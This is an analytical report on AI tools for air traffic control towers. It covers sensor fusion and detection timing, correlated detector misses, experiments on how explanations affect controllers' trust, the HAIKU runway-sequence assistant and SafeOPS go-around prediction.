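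Late fusion is easier to assure because engineers can test and replace each detector separately. But a detector may discard faint evidence that would have been useful when combined with evidence from the others. The 2025 version of APSARA displays the video and radio speech outputs without fusing them and leaves the controller to combine them, which is safe as long as the controller has time.

### Late transcripts and conflicting inputs

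Different sources take different amounts of time to process. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes an open simulator for measuring these delays, built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The simulator combines radio speech, camera pictures and ADS-B, the signal by which an aircraft broadcasts its own position. Researchers can swap in different models and have people play the pilot or the controller. The demonstration system in effect uses late fusion: separate models process speech and video, simple logic checks the ADS-B tracks for conflicts, and a language model turns the results into warnings.

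In runway conflict scenarios, the average delay was about 0.4 seconds for vision and 5.9 seconds for speech recognition, and the first warning came after about 7.7 seconds on average. An arriving aircraft at two miles a minute covers 25 metres in 0.4 seconds and over 360 metres in 5.9 seconds. These are preliminary figures from one set of models. Faster recognisers would reduce the gap, but speech recognition will always lag somewhat behind vision because a person needs a few seconds to finish a sentence.

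The lag can create false conflicts. Suppose a controller starts to say "cleared for take-off" at 10:00:00, the aircraft begins to roll at 10:00:04, and the transcript is ready at 10:00:06. Software that compares the latest picture with the latest transcript will raise a false alarm about a take-off without clearance during the two seconds before the transcript arrives. To prevent this, engineers can label each input with the time of the event, as AIRHILT does with a common set of timestamps, and keep the last several seconds of data from every source. The software can then match the picture from 10:00:04 with the words from 10:00:00, although it still has to wait for the transcript. Waiting is reasonable before questioning whether an aircraft has a clearance, but an alert about a van in front of a landing aircraft should go out on the video alone.

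Even with perfect timing, sources will sometimes disagree, and the best response depends on why. If the video shows a van missing from the surveillance display, the van may have no transponder. If radar shows an aircraft missing from the video, fog may be hiding it. If a pilot reports having left the runway but the video shows the aircraft's tail still over it, the pilot may have reported a little early. In all three cases, it is safer to treat the runway as occupied until the controller has resolved the disagreement.

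A single combined score can hide such conflicts. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, as do two scores of 0.5, but in the first case one source is probably wrong, while in the second neither has much evidence. A short message such as "vehicle on video, no radar track" would help the controller. Controllers in TRUSTY's workshops warned against diluting explanations with too much information, so a designer would probably have to reserve such messages for disagreements that affect the runway.

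Garib and colleagues argue for judging these systems by time to first warning and number of conflicts avoided, because scores such as word error rate don't capture how errors interact with traffic and the people involved. Those measures would suit APSARA and SAFER too, since a recogniser that made fewer errors but took three seconds longer could make a warning system worse.

### When both detectors miss the same van

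The main safety argument for combining sources is that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a video detector and a second detector each miss 5% of intrusions, and the controller gets an alert if either one works. If the misses are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

That is one intrusion in 400. But misses often occur together, and statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two detectors always fail on the same events. When both have the same miss rate p, the chance of a joint miss is:

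p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. The pair misses one intrusion in 60, nearly seven times as many as before. Once the first detector has missed a van, the second has about a 34% chance of missing it too, instead of 5%.

Ordinary weather can produce a correlation of 0.3 between the detectors' misses. Suppose 5% of intrusions happen in fog, each detector misses 57% of those and 2.3% of the rest, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each detector then misses about 5% of intrusions overall, and both miss the same intrusion about 1.7% of the time. That average overstates the joint miss rate in clear weather, which is only 0.05%, and understates it in fog, where it is 32% and the controller is also least able to see the van on the screen.

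This example applies better to two cameras than to a camera and a radar, because fog has little effect on radar. Each combination of sources has its own shared weaknesses, several of which come from how airports work.

| Condition | Video | Pilots' speech | Radar and transponder signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Objects fade or disappear | Pilots can't see the hazard, so they don't report it | Little effect |
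| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens and low contrast hide objects | Pilots see less, and cockpit noise may rise | Rain can clutter surface radar |
| Van without a transponder | Visible in a clear view | A report depends on a pilot seeing it | Only surface radar can show it |
| Parked airliner in the way | Hides the van | Hides the van from some crews | Can block or reflect signals |
| Network failure at the airport | Picture lost or frozen | Sound may be lost | Data may be lost |

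The table shows why speech may add little to video in fog. Fog doesn't affect a microphone, but a pilot who can't see the van has nothing to report, so even a perfect speech recogniser would produce no alert. Speech is more useful for hazards that a crew can feel or read from instruments, such as wind shear or an engine failure, and for showing which movements the controller has authorised.

Radar and video are probably a better pair for finding intruders in fog, but only if the airport has surface radar or the vehicles carry transponders. At a small airport without radar, a system designed for four inputs would have at most three.

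Software can also make physically separate sources fail together. If radar supplied the boxes for training a video detector, as in the labelling method above, the detector may be poor at finding the objects that radar misses. If the flight plan contains an error, the software may put the wrong callsign on the radar track and leave the correct one off the list that guides the speech recogniser, so the two sources appear to agree because both used the same faulty record. This is a common-cause failure, a risk that also arises at Heathrow, where Aimee and the controller's display share a radar.

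To find out how strongly misses are correlated, developers have to run both detectors on the same events and count the joint misses. A large test in mixed weather is an inefficient way to do this. If the true joint miss rate were 1.7%, a test with 100 intrusions would show no joint misses 18% of the time, and the developers might conclude that the detectors were independent. If the joint miss rate in fog were 32%, ten intrusions in fog would produce at least one joint miss 98% of the time. A team could keep a van and driver ready for foggy mornings and drive onto a closed runway ten times.

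## Experiments on explanations and controllers' trust

When software alerts a controller by drawing a red box around a van, the controller has seconds to decide whether to believe it. Researchers often argue that an explanation makes this decision safer, because a controller who knows the reason for an alert can better judge when to rely on it. Experiments have tested only part of this argument, because they have recorded what controllers think of explanations and how their brain activity changes, but rarely whether controllers catch the software's mistakes.

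### TRUSTY's test with 17 controllers

The TRUSTY project, which built APSARA, held its final validation in ENAC's simulators in the first two weeks of March 2025. ENAC reports that 17 expert controllers managed two airfields. They handled pushback, taxiing and take-offs by radio at Toulouse-Blagnac. They also supervised Muret-Lherm remotely, without direct contact with its pilots, while software flagged events in the video and audio.

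Testing explanations while controllers handle other traffic is more realistic than showing people an explanation and asking what they think of it. A controller giving a taxi route at Blagnac has little attention to spare for a paragraph about Muret. But the controllers couldn't speak to Muret's pilots, so they couldn't tell an aircraft to go around when the software reported a van. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether alerts changed controllers' instructions to pilots, which would be the clearest sign that they relied on them.

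ENAC says the experiment aimed to understand how people interact with AI and "was not about measuring controller performance". That is reasonable for an early prototype, but it means that even high trust ratings could not show that the explanations improved safety.

The April 2025 announcement doesn't describe the levels of explanation that the team compared or the results. CORDIS mentions dashboards and "data storytelling", which explains the factors behind a prediction in narrative form. Its list of project results includes a validation report with qualitative and quantitative analysis, and a 2026 conference paper by Kebir, Veyrié, Cavagnetto and colleagues. Deep Blue, one of the partners, posted a small open spreadsheet, *Situational Awareness Data* (2026), but its record doesn't identify the test that produced the data. Situational awareness is more closely related to safety than whether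 controllers like a tool, but a controller can follow the traffic well and still accept a false alert.

### Heatmaps for aircraft in conflict

An earlier experiment at ENAC has much fuller published results. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared two displays in tests with 11 experts and 10 students. The experts, mostly instructors, averaged 15 years of operational experience, and the students were about to leave for their first control centres. All worked on conflicts between aircraft en route (cruising between airports).

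A genetic algorithm proposed the solutions. It started with many candidate sets of flight paths and scored each by how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many turns they needed. It kept mostly the best candidates, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. One display, the "black box", showed only the best solution, with the order of the turns and the closest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heatmap of what the algorithm had tried. Green areas marked changes that kept the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked changes that didn't. The heatmap let a controller see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or how long it could delay the turn.

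Cartocci and colleagues recorded EEG with eight electrodes and calculated a workload index:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the EEG signal. Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall with more mental effort, so the index goes up. A second index, meant to capture acceptance, compared alpha activity on the right and left sides of the forehead. The participants also filled in questionnaires.

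| Outcome | Heatmap compared with black box | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| EEG workload index | Lower (p = 0.034, effect size 0.22) | No clear difference (p = 0.454, 0.03) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Reported as higher (p = 0.048, 0.19) | Higher (p = 0.002, 0.41) |
| Expected benefit to own work | No clear difference (p = 0.620, 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.001, 0.46) |
| EEG acceptance index | No clear difference (p = 0.070, 0.16) | No clear difference (p = 0.094, 0.14) |

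The effect sizes are partial eta squared, recalculated from the paper's sums of squares by dividing the variation due to an effect by that variation plus the leftover error. For workload, this gives 0.313 / (0.313 + 1.139), or 0.22. The paper reports 0.016 under the same name, but that figure results from dividing by all the variation in the data, most of which is differences between people. The heatmap made a moderate difference to the same person's index, but this was tiny compared with the differences between people.

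The average change in workload was about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal distribution, roughly seven people in ten would have a lower workload index with the heatmap and three in ten a higher one. The evidence for the heatmap's effects is also fragile, because a common correction for testing four outcomes lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Neither heatmap result would pass that threshold, though both significant differences between students and experts would.

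A second analysis of the same experiment, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, raises a bigger problem for the result on willingness. It included a third display, a storyboard of the solution's steps. Using the same two questions, whether participants would like to use the tool and whether they liked the interface, it found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heatmap (p = 0.033). In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box. Of the ten students, six leaned towards the black box for future use, three towards the heatmap and one towards the storyboard.

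The two papers can't both be right about the direction of the difference, unless they selected or processed the answers differently. Cartocci and colleagues' test shows only that two averages differ, so swapping the labels would not change its p-value. The project's data are public, so a reanalysis could probably resolve the disagreement. Until then, the interviews favour Hurter and colleagues' version, at least for the experts.

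The lower workload index is also hard to interpret. The heatmap may have made the proposal easier to understand, or people may have examined it less critically. Aricò and colleagues interpret a higher index in their alert experiment as useful engagement, while Cartocci and colleagues interpret a lower one as reduced effort. The index alone can't confirm either interpretation. Measures of speed, accuracy and errors could help, but Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have none.

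In the experiment Hurter and colleagues describe, participants studied the algorithm's proposal and then drew their own solution, so researchers could compare the two and count how often participants followed the proposal. However, the procedure they describe includes no deliberately wrong proposals, without which researchers cannot tell justified reliance from over-reliance.

### What doesn't carry over to a tower

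Cartocci and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to en-route control and suggest that busy towers may need something simpler, such as colour-coded alerts. The most obvious reason is that tower controllers have less time. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had up to a minute to study the display, and an aircraft two miles from the runway would land within that minute.

The displays also differ. Experts complained that the heatmap could hide information on a radar screen. On a camera picture, the same shading might cover a van the controller is looking for. The participants had no other traffic to manage, whereas a controller in multiple mode may also have to handle calls from a second airport.

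The heatmap shows why one turn is better than another, whereas a tower controller with a runway alert wants to know whether a van is really there, and can often find out by looking. The experiment also used a genetic algorithm rather than a learned detector, so it doesn't show how controllers respond to a system that overlooks grey aircraft on wet concrete.

The difference between students and experts may transfer better to towers. Hurter and colleagues found that students trusted the proposals more than experts did, and more often began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm's was different. A provider that tested a tower tool only on trainees could therefore get an overly favourable result.

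### Acceptance, trust and correct reliance

Acceptance is willingness to use a tool, and trust is confidence that it will perform well. Questionnaires can measure both, but they can't measure calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in each situation. If a detector's alerts are right 95% of the time on a clear day and 60% at dusk, a controller with calibrated trust checks far more of them at dusk.

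Correct reliance is stricter still, because it concerns individual alerts: the controller acts on the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Suppose 90% of alerts are right and a controller follows 90% of them, chosen at random. The rate of reliance matches the reliability perfectly, but the controller makes the right decision only 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Following every alert would give 90%. To do better, the controller has to tell good alerts from bad ones. An explanation improves safety only if it helps with this, not if it just raises trust in every alert.

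Explanations can expose an agent's mistakes. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while two software agents handled simulated en-route traffic. One agent highlighted the aircraft it treated as relevant to each decision. The controllers noticed that it treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk when their speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Their trust fell as such errors recurred. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency doesn't guarantee trust but lets people decide whether the agent's behaviour deserves it.

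That is a better outcome than a high rating, although the findings are preliminary and the controllers were observers with no traffic of their own. Experience also matters. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied British controllers and instructors at work and place their tools within a wider "trust architecture" of people and practices that keeps the service dependable. On-screen explanations can't replace those people and practices.

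### A convincing reason for a wrong alert

Suppose two vans, Checker 1 and Checker 2, are inspecting runway 12 at a remote airport while Nordic 421 is three miles from landing. Checker 1 drives off at the near end. As it turns round on the taxiway, its front briefly overlaps the runway region in the picture again, and the software counts it as a second vehicle leaving. The controller's screen shows the alert "Runway vacated, 2 of 2 vehicles clear" beside a close-up of a yellow van behind the holding line, with a score of 0.96.

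The close-up is genuine and shows a van off the runway. But Checker 2 is still at the far end, only a few pixels high in the panorama.

A controller who got no alert would wait for Checker 2 to report clear and then scan the runway. A controller who saw only "runway vacated" might still do both, because the message offers nothing to look at. The close-up makes it tempting to skip the scan because it looks like evidence. Testing whether the explanation matched the software's calculation would not find the fault, because the software did base its count on that van. Listing both callsigns with their last known positions would be safer. Checker 2 would have no position off the runway beside its name, which would prompt a radio call.

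To find out whether explanations cause this kind of mistake, researchers have to include wrong alerts on purpose and record what controllers do. The invented figures below show why the overall success rate isn't enough.

| Result from 100 alerts | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts followed, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong alerts followed, out of 20 | 6 | 12 |
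| Right decisions in total | 78 | 84 |

With explanations, the controllers make more correct decisions and would probably report more trust, but they also follow twice as many wrong alerts. If following a wrong alert means clearing an aircraft to land on an occupied runway, the explanations have made the team more dangerous.

Psychologists separate the ability to tell right from wrong alerts from the general tendency to say yes. The usual measure of the ability is d′:

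d′ = z(share of correct alerts followed) − z(share of wrong alerts followed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.30), or about 1.37. With them, it is z(0.95) − z(0.60), or about 1.39. People's ability has hardly changed, and the explanations have mainly made them more willing to agree.

In an experiment on a runway alert, eye tracking could also show whether the controller looked along the whole runway before acting, and radio recordings could show whether they called the second van. The experiment would need a baseline in which controllers handle the same events without any software, since a controller might miss Checker 2 unaided. Researchers could also add a condition with empty explanations, such as "the system has analysed the camera image". If these raised reliance as much as real explanations, the increase would not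 be due to the explanations' content.

Wrong alerts have to be fairly rare, or the controllers will learn to distrust the system within an hour, so the samples are small. If 17 controllers each met two wrong alerts, the test would record only 34 responses. An error rate of 30% would then have a margin of about 15 percentage points either way, even if all the responses were independent. The test could detect a doubling like the one in the table, but it could easily miss a smaller increase that was still serious.

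### When controllers want a reason

Controllers don't want an explanation for everything. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. Three of the controllers were qualified for aerodrome control. The controllers imagined that software had proposed a solution to a conflict in a busy sector, then considered 11 reasons they might want an explanation.

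All eight participants wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for explaining their decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the software or to understand why it had treated two similar cases differently. When they already agreed with the advice, seven saw no need for an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on request.

Half of the eight controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the software's advice, and one thought it could completely change a decision. Another said there was no point in reading the software's reasons after rejecting its advice. Five also thought explanations were unnecessary when they doubted the system in general, and one pointed out that a sceptical controller would doubt the explanation too.

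The controllers ranked reports and communication as the least important of the 11 goals and safety as the most important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. They therefore wanted explanations most where the least was at stake in live traffic. The interviews covered hypothetical situations, and controllers might answer differently just after receiving a puzzling alert.

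A live explanation in a tower is probably most useful when the software and the controller disagree. If the software reports a vehicle on a runway that looks empty to the controller, a message such as "van, far end, behind parked aircraft" helps them check the right place. A chart of the pixels that most influenced the detector would take longer to read and help less. At an illustrative four words a second, a four-word message takes one second and a 20-word explanation takes five, during which an arriving aircraft covers about 300 metres.

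The controllers' own suggestions were similar. They proposed a "Why?" button, keywords instead of full sentences, and a way to switch explanations off. One preferred text and pictures to sound, which is easy to mishear. They wanted more detail afterwards, when they could replay the radar picture without traffic waiting. *Towards a unified taxonomy* (2025) surveyed controllers and drone experts about drone traffic. Respondents considered transparency especially important when automation failed. In normal operation, they generally preferred operational information to engineering detail.

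Simulations for the European TAPAS project had similar results. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested one tool for planning traffic flows a day ahead and another for resolving conflicts in flight. The planning tool showed, step by step, how the algorithm reached its solution. Operators found this too much for daily work but thought it would probably be useful in training and certification. For the conflict tool, the team showed only minimal information and moved it from a second screen to the radar display so that controllers didn't have to look away.

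TAPAS also produced a good argument against relying on explanations at all. The planners already trusted a delay-allocation algorithm that was a black box to them, because it solved the problem. According to SESAR JU's summary of the project's findings, trust matters more to operators than explanations do. Fennedy and colleagues cite another project, MAHALO, in which matching the advice to a controller's own way of working made a difference, but the amount of transparency had no main effect.

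This argument is strong for tools that give quick and frequent feedback. A planner can see every day whether the delays worked. A controller at a quiet airport may see only a few real runway intrusions in a career, so they can't learn from experience how often the detector misses one. For rare hazards, providers need test results and staged failures in training.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* presents a design method for six aviation uses, including a tower assistant. Designers use it to decide what to show, when, for how long and in how much detail. TRUSTY's researchers want the system to make some of these decisions itself.

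### Adapting explanations to brain and skin signals

One of TRUSTY's aims is an "adaptive level of explanation" that depends on the user's cognitive state, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Mälardalen University's *D5.2 Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI* (2025) covers measuring stress and mental load with EEG and skin conductance, as well as passive brain-computer interfaces, which monitor brain signals without the person trying to control anything.

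Adapting explanations to a controller's workload is sensible. A controller with time to spare can use a full explanation, but an overloaded one needs only a few words and may be too busy to press a button to shorten the text. Software that could detect overload could shorten the explanation automatically.

Overload is hard to recognise reliably, partly because it is rare. Suppose a classifier assesses a controller over 1,000 half-minute periods, and the controller is overloaded in 50 of them. If the classifier recognises 80% of the overloaded periods and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. About 70% of the shortened explanations would then appear when the controller had time for more. The controller would also get the long version in ten overloaded periods.

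In the heatmap experiment, about 93% of the variation in the workload index came from differences between people, so a threshold that suits one controller could be useless for another. Engineers would have to calibrate the system for each person, and perhaps for each shift. Cartocci and colleagues note that fatigue, stress and electrical noise can also affect EEG readings. Their participants sat at a screen, whereas tower controllers talk on the radio and keep turning their heads, and both disturb the signal.

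The alert itself can cause a false reading of overload. A sudden warning about a van may startle the controller and raise their skin conductance. If the software classifies this as overload, it will remove the explanation for the alert just when the controller wants to know where the van is. Designers could prevent this by setting the level of explanation before the alert appears and keeping it unchanged until the event is over.

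Privacy is easier to protect in a laboratory than at work. CORDIS lists TRUSTY documents on informed consent and on handling personal data, and the volunteers in the heatmap study could withdraw at any time. A controller whose job requires a headset has less freedom to refuse. The recordings might reveal signs of fatigue or stress that a manager could use in rostering or discipline. The workstation could delete the raw signals as soon as it had chosen a display level, but investigators of an incident could not then find out why the controller had seen the short version.

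A changing display is also harder to assure. Suppose a system has 12 kinds of alert and engineers test each in five combinations of light and weather, for a total of 60 tests. Three levels of explanation raise this to 180. If the level can change while an alert is on the screen, there are also six possible switches to test. The classifier is a learned component with its own training data and errors, and a dried-out electrode could now make the display fail. Controllers would have to learn that the same alert can look different from one hour to the next.

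In another European project, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, 2026) specify a strategy for adapting how tasks pass between controller and software, but only for non-critical support tasks. By that standard, a runway alert should always have the same wording, colour and position, and only the optional detail should vary.

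Traffic would probably be a better trigger than brain activity. For example, the software could show only the object and its location when an aircraft is within two minutes of landing, and add the reason at other times. Engineers can test this rule with recorded traffic, and it needs no data about the controller's body. The rule wouldn't detect that a controller was tired or busy with a phone call, so a provider would still need the "Why?" button and a supervisor who notices when someone needs relief.

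## Tower assistants that propose sequences and predict go-arounds

Two European projects have built tower assistants that deal with the next few minutes of traffic. HAIKU's assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway, and SafeOPS tried to predict go-arounds. A controller who doubts a red box around a van can look for the van, but cannot check these outputs by looking because the events have not happened yet. Published tests of both used simulators and recorded data, not live traffic.

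### How HAIKU's assistant orders the runway

The EU-funded HAIKU project developed prototypes of six aviation assistants. Its tower prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), is for busy periods at Alicante, a Spanish airport with one runway. According to *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025), ISA uses a learned model to estimate how many seconds remain until each arrival lands. An optimiser then searches for the order of arrivals and departures in which the last aircraft finishes using the runway as early as possible, within constraints based on advice from Alicante's controllers.

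ISA's inputs include each aircraft's position, track and airspeed, updated every second, and its type, parking stand and clearances. It also needs a minimum time between consecutive flights. ISA doesn't use camera images, so it could work the same way in a conventional tower.

Suppose an arrival touches down at 0 seconds and leaves the runway at 50. A departure then needs 80 seconds to line up, take off and get clear, so it is clear at 130. If the model expects the next arrival at 150 seconds, the departure fits between the two arrivals with 20 seconds to spare. If that arrival speeds up and the estimate drops to 120, the departure no longer fits, so ISA moves the arrival up to second place and the departure waits until 170.

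An error of a little over 20 seconds in the estimated landing time would also change the order, and Venditti and colleagues don't report how large the model's errors are. If the estimate wavered around 130 seconds, the order could switch repeatedly. The optimiser is designed for efficiency and accounts for safety only through its constraints. If aircraft take longer to leave a wet runway and nobody increases the minimum time between flights, ISA will propose sequences with too little time between flights.

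Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes ISA as a neural network, but Venditti and colleagues say it uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Their account is more detailed and probably more reliable. It also suggests that ISA would be easier to assess for safety, because machine learning is used only for the landing times and engineers can inspect the optimiser's constraints.

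ISA offers four levels of explanation, each with an intended reading time. Level 1 gives an overview of expected traffic and takes under five seconds to read. Level 2 takes under ten seconds and appears when the controller hovers over an aircraft's number in the sequence. Clicking the number opens Level 3, which shows the data and steps behind a change and can take up to a minute to read. Level 4 is a log of the whole session for debriefing and training.

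The team expects controllers to use Level 2 most. Its basic text is "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time, and after a swap it also names the other aircraft. The text is quick to read but gives the optimiser's result without a reason. In an example from Kirwan and colleagues, ISA indicates that the gap has become too small for the departure because the next arrival has sped up. This message is more useful because the controller can check the arrival's speed on the radar display.

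### Accepting, changing or rejecting an order

If the controller does nothing, ISA applies the new order after a short time. Kirwan therefore puts ISA in EASA's category 2A, although a tool that only suggested an order would look more like 1B. The controller can veto the change, trigger a new calculation or switch ISA off. Venditti and colleagues say the user can also adjust the time between flights, whereas Kirwan says controllers can't modify ISA's parameters. The two papers may describe different versions of ISA.

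Applying an order by default saves the controller a click, but a controller who does not object may only be busy. The same problem arose with the speech recogniser that accepted its own entries after ten seconds. The immediate risk is limited because the controller still has to clear each aircraft to land or take off, but they may already have told a departing crew to expect to go next.

Kirwan and colleagues worked through several situations in which ISA and the controller could have different information. If the connection to the display failed, the old order would stay on the strips. The version that Venditti and colleagues describe shows the connection status there, which should help. If a flying school began flights without notice, its aircraft would appear on radar but have no strips. ISA could then propose an order that was efficient for the other aircraft but didn't account for these.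 The team wanted ISA to fit manually created strips into the order, but somebody would still have to notice the aircraft and create the strips.

The order could also change during a handover between controllers, so the team proposed adding a short briefing about ISA to the handover checklist.

### Kirwan's requirements

Kirwan, who works for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, turned seven decades of human factors research into 165 requirements for systems like ISA. The requirements are questions in eight areas, from the roles of person and software to training and staffing, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. Between December 2023 and January 2025, design teams answered the questions for ISA and two cockpit assistants, typically taking a full day per system. Each answer was yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, with a justification.

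The answers below concern ISA. The one about alerts comes from the earlier review by Kirwan and colleagues.

| Question | Recorded answer | What the justification shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software's autonomy change during use, and who decides? | To be decided | ISA applies a new order unless the controller acts, and the controller can switch it off |
| Can the person change parameters to explore alternatives? | No, or to be decided | Controllers can't do this |
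| Is it clear when the situation behind an alert has been resolved? | Yes | Some participants missed the arrows that mark a new order |
| Can the person detect the software's errors and step in? | Yes | Users noticed errors in simulations, mostly caused by faulty databases |
| Do users avoid over-trusting the software, and do they learn to recognise its malfunctions? | Yes | Users knew it was a prototype, and nobody taught them to recognise malfunctions |

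The last "yes" is wrong for half of the question. It is weak evidence for the other half, because people who know they are testing a prototype are likely to be more careful than people who have used an approved tool for two years.

The review was still useful because it led the team to consider more visible arrows and a better handover, changes that are cheaper to make before installation. Kirwan reports that the design teams found the exercise helpful and sometimes provocative, and that controllers took part in a structured search for hazards.

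But the requirements mainly test the quality of the design. The design team answers the questions, and most are about whether a feature or activity exists, not how often it prevents an error. For example, the team could answer "yes" to whether controllers can detect errors if they catch 60% of them or 99%. Some answers would be better evidence of operational safety if the team had to provide measurements, such as those on whether trainees have seen the software give incorrect advice and whether displays independent of the AI let people verify the true state of the system. A provider could use the answers to identify claims for an assurance case, then test those claims with staged faults.

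Kirwan asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months instead of days, so that habits have time to form. Venditti and colleagues planned to run a final validation of ISA at the end of 2025 with a more realistic prototype, but the results don't seem to be public.

### What SafeOPS tried to predict

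When traffic is heavy, a controller may let a departure take off between two arrivals. If the second arrival goes around, both aircraft may be climbing close together, and at some airports their standard routes cross. If the arrival is in cloud, the controller may not know at once that it is going around, because pilots have to fly and navigate before they report it. A few minutes' warning would let the controller hold the departure.

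SafeOPS ran until the end of 2022. *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly two years of aircraft position broadcasts and weather reports from two major European airports. The data covered about 605,000 approaches and 1,883 go-arounds, or roughly three go-arounds per 1,000 approaches. For each approach, the team calculated over 200 features, such as the aircraft's approach performance, the weather and the airport's traffic in the previous hour. When each aircraft was six, four and two miles from the runway, a model predicted whether it would land or go around.

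*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports results for Munich, where 646 of 227,044 approaches ended in a go-around. The model's precision was 90.9% and its recall 7.8% at six miles, 87.1% and 20.9% at four miles, and 88.0% and 34.1% at two miles. It predicted more of the go-arounds as the aircraft came closer, but still missed about two in three at two miles.

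These percentages match a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of Munich's total. If that was the test set, the model gave 11 warnings at six miles, of which ten were right, and 31 at four miles, of which 27 were right. The exact 95% confidence intervals for its precision would be about 59% to 99.8% at six miles and about 70% to 96% at four. Even with 227,044 approaches, the project had little evidence about how reliable the warnings were, because the model gave so few.

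### Why most warnings of a rare event can be false

High precision is unusual for such a rare event. Suppose 3 in 1,000 approaches end in a go-around, and a model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of landings. In 10,000 approaches, there are 30 go-arounds and 9,970 landings. The model gives 24 correct warnings and about 100 false ones:

precision = 24 / (24 + 99.7) ≈ 19%

The model classifies nearly 99% of approaches correctly, but only about one in five of its warnings is right. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because a program that never gave a warning would score higher, at 99.7%.

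The general formula uses the share of approaches that end in a go-around (b), the recall (r) and the share of landings wrongly flagged (f):

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

To raise precision to 90% without losing recall, the false-warning rate f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.027%, or one false warning in 3,700 landings.

Designers can also raise the model's alarm threshold, but it will then miss more go-arounds. An earlier study, *Predicting airplane go arounds* (2020), shows the opposite trade-off. Its model caught half of all go-arounds but wrongly flagged just under 7% of landings. The table applies the rates from that model and from SafeOPS at four miles to the same 10,000 approaches. The models used different data, so the comparison only illustrates the effect of the rates.

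| Model | Go-arounds caught, out of 30 | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative model | 24 | About 100 | About 1 in 5 |
| *Predicting airplane go arounds* | 15 | Up to about 700 | About 1 in 50 |
| SafeOPS at four miles | About 6 | About 1 | About 7 in 8 |

The SafeOPS team set a high threshold for warnings because controllers wanted to treat a warning as almost certain. The team aimed for about 90% precision, accepting that the tool would catch only about 20% of go-arounds. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, controllers found it acceptable for the tool to miss some go-arounds if its warnings were that precise.

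At an airport with 350 arrivals a day, the illustrative model would give about four warnings a day, and on average fewer than one would be correct. Controllers would probably learn to ignore the warnings, including the correct ones.

Because the threshold is high, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of a go-around only slightly. Before the aircraft reaches four miles, that chance is 3 in 1,000, and without a warning it falls to about 2.4 in 1,000. A controller who had seen several correct warnings might still read the absence of one as a sign that the aircraft will land, and plan a tighter departure.

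### What controllers did with the warnings

The SafeOPS team tested possible responses with five controllers between June and August 2022. The controllers watched an imitation radar screen showing two aircraft and gave instructions to a simulation operator. The scenario assumed low visibility, heavy traffic, and conflicting departure and go-around routes. The team scripted the warnings instead of generating them with the model.

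The effect of a warning depended on when it came. Without one, the arrival went around 0.9 miles from the runway, just after the departure had taken off. The aircraft came within 1.93 miles of each other horizontally while less than 300 metres apart in height. The standard requires either 3 miles or 300 metres, so the controller had lost separation.

| Warning given at | If the aircraft really was going to go around | If it was going to land |
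|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | The departure already had its take-off clearance, so almost nothing changed | It landed normally |
| 4 miles | The departure was on the runway. The controller kept it there and ordered the arrival to go around. The aircraft stayed safely separated | The controller ordered a needless go-around |
| 6 miles | The controller kept the departure off the runway. The aircraft stayed safely separated, but the departure lost its gap | It landed normally, but the departure lost its gap |

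The true warnings at four and six miles clearly helped in this scenario. The aircraft kept more than 1,000 metres of vertical separation whenever they were within 3 miles of each other. Once both were airborne, the controller also had to perform only one coordinating action instead of three.

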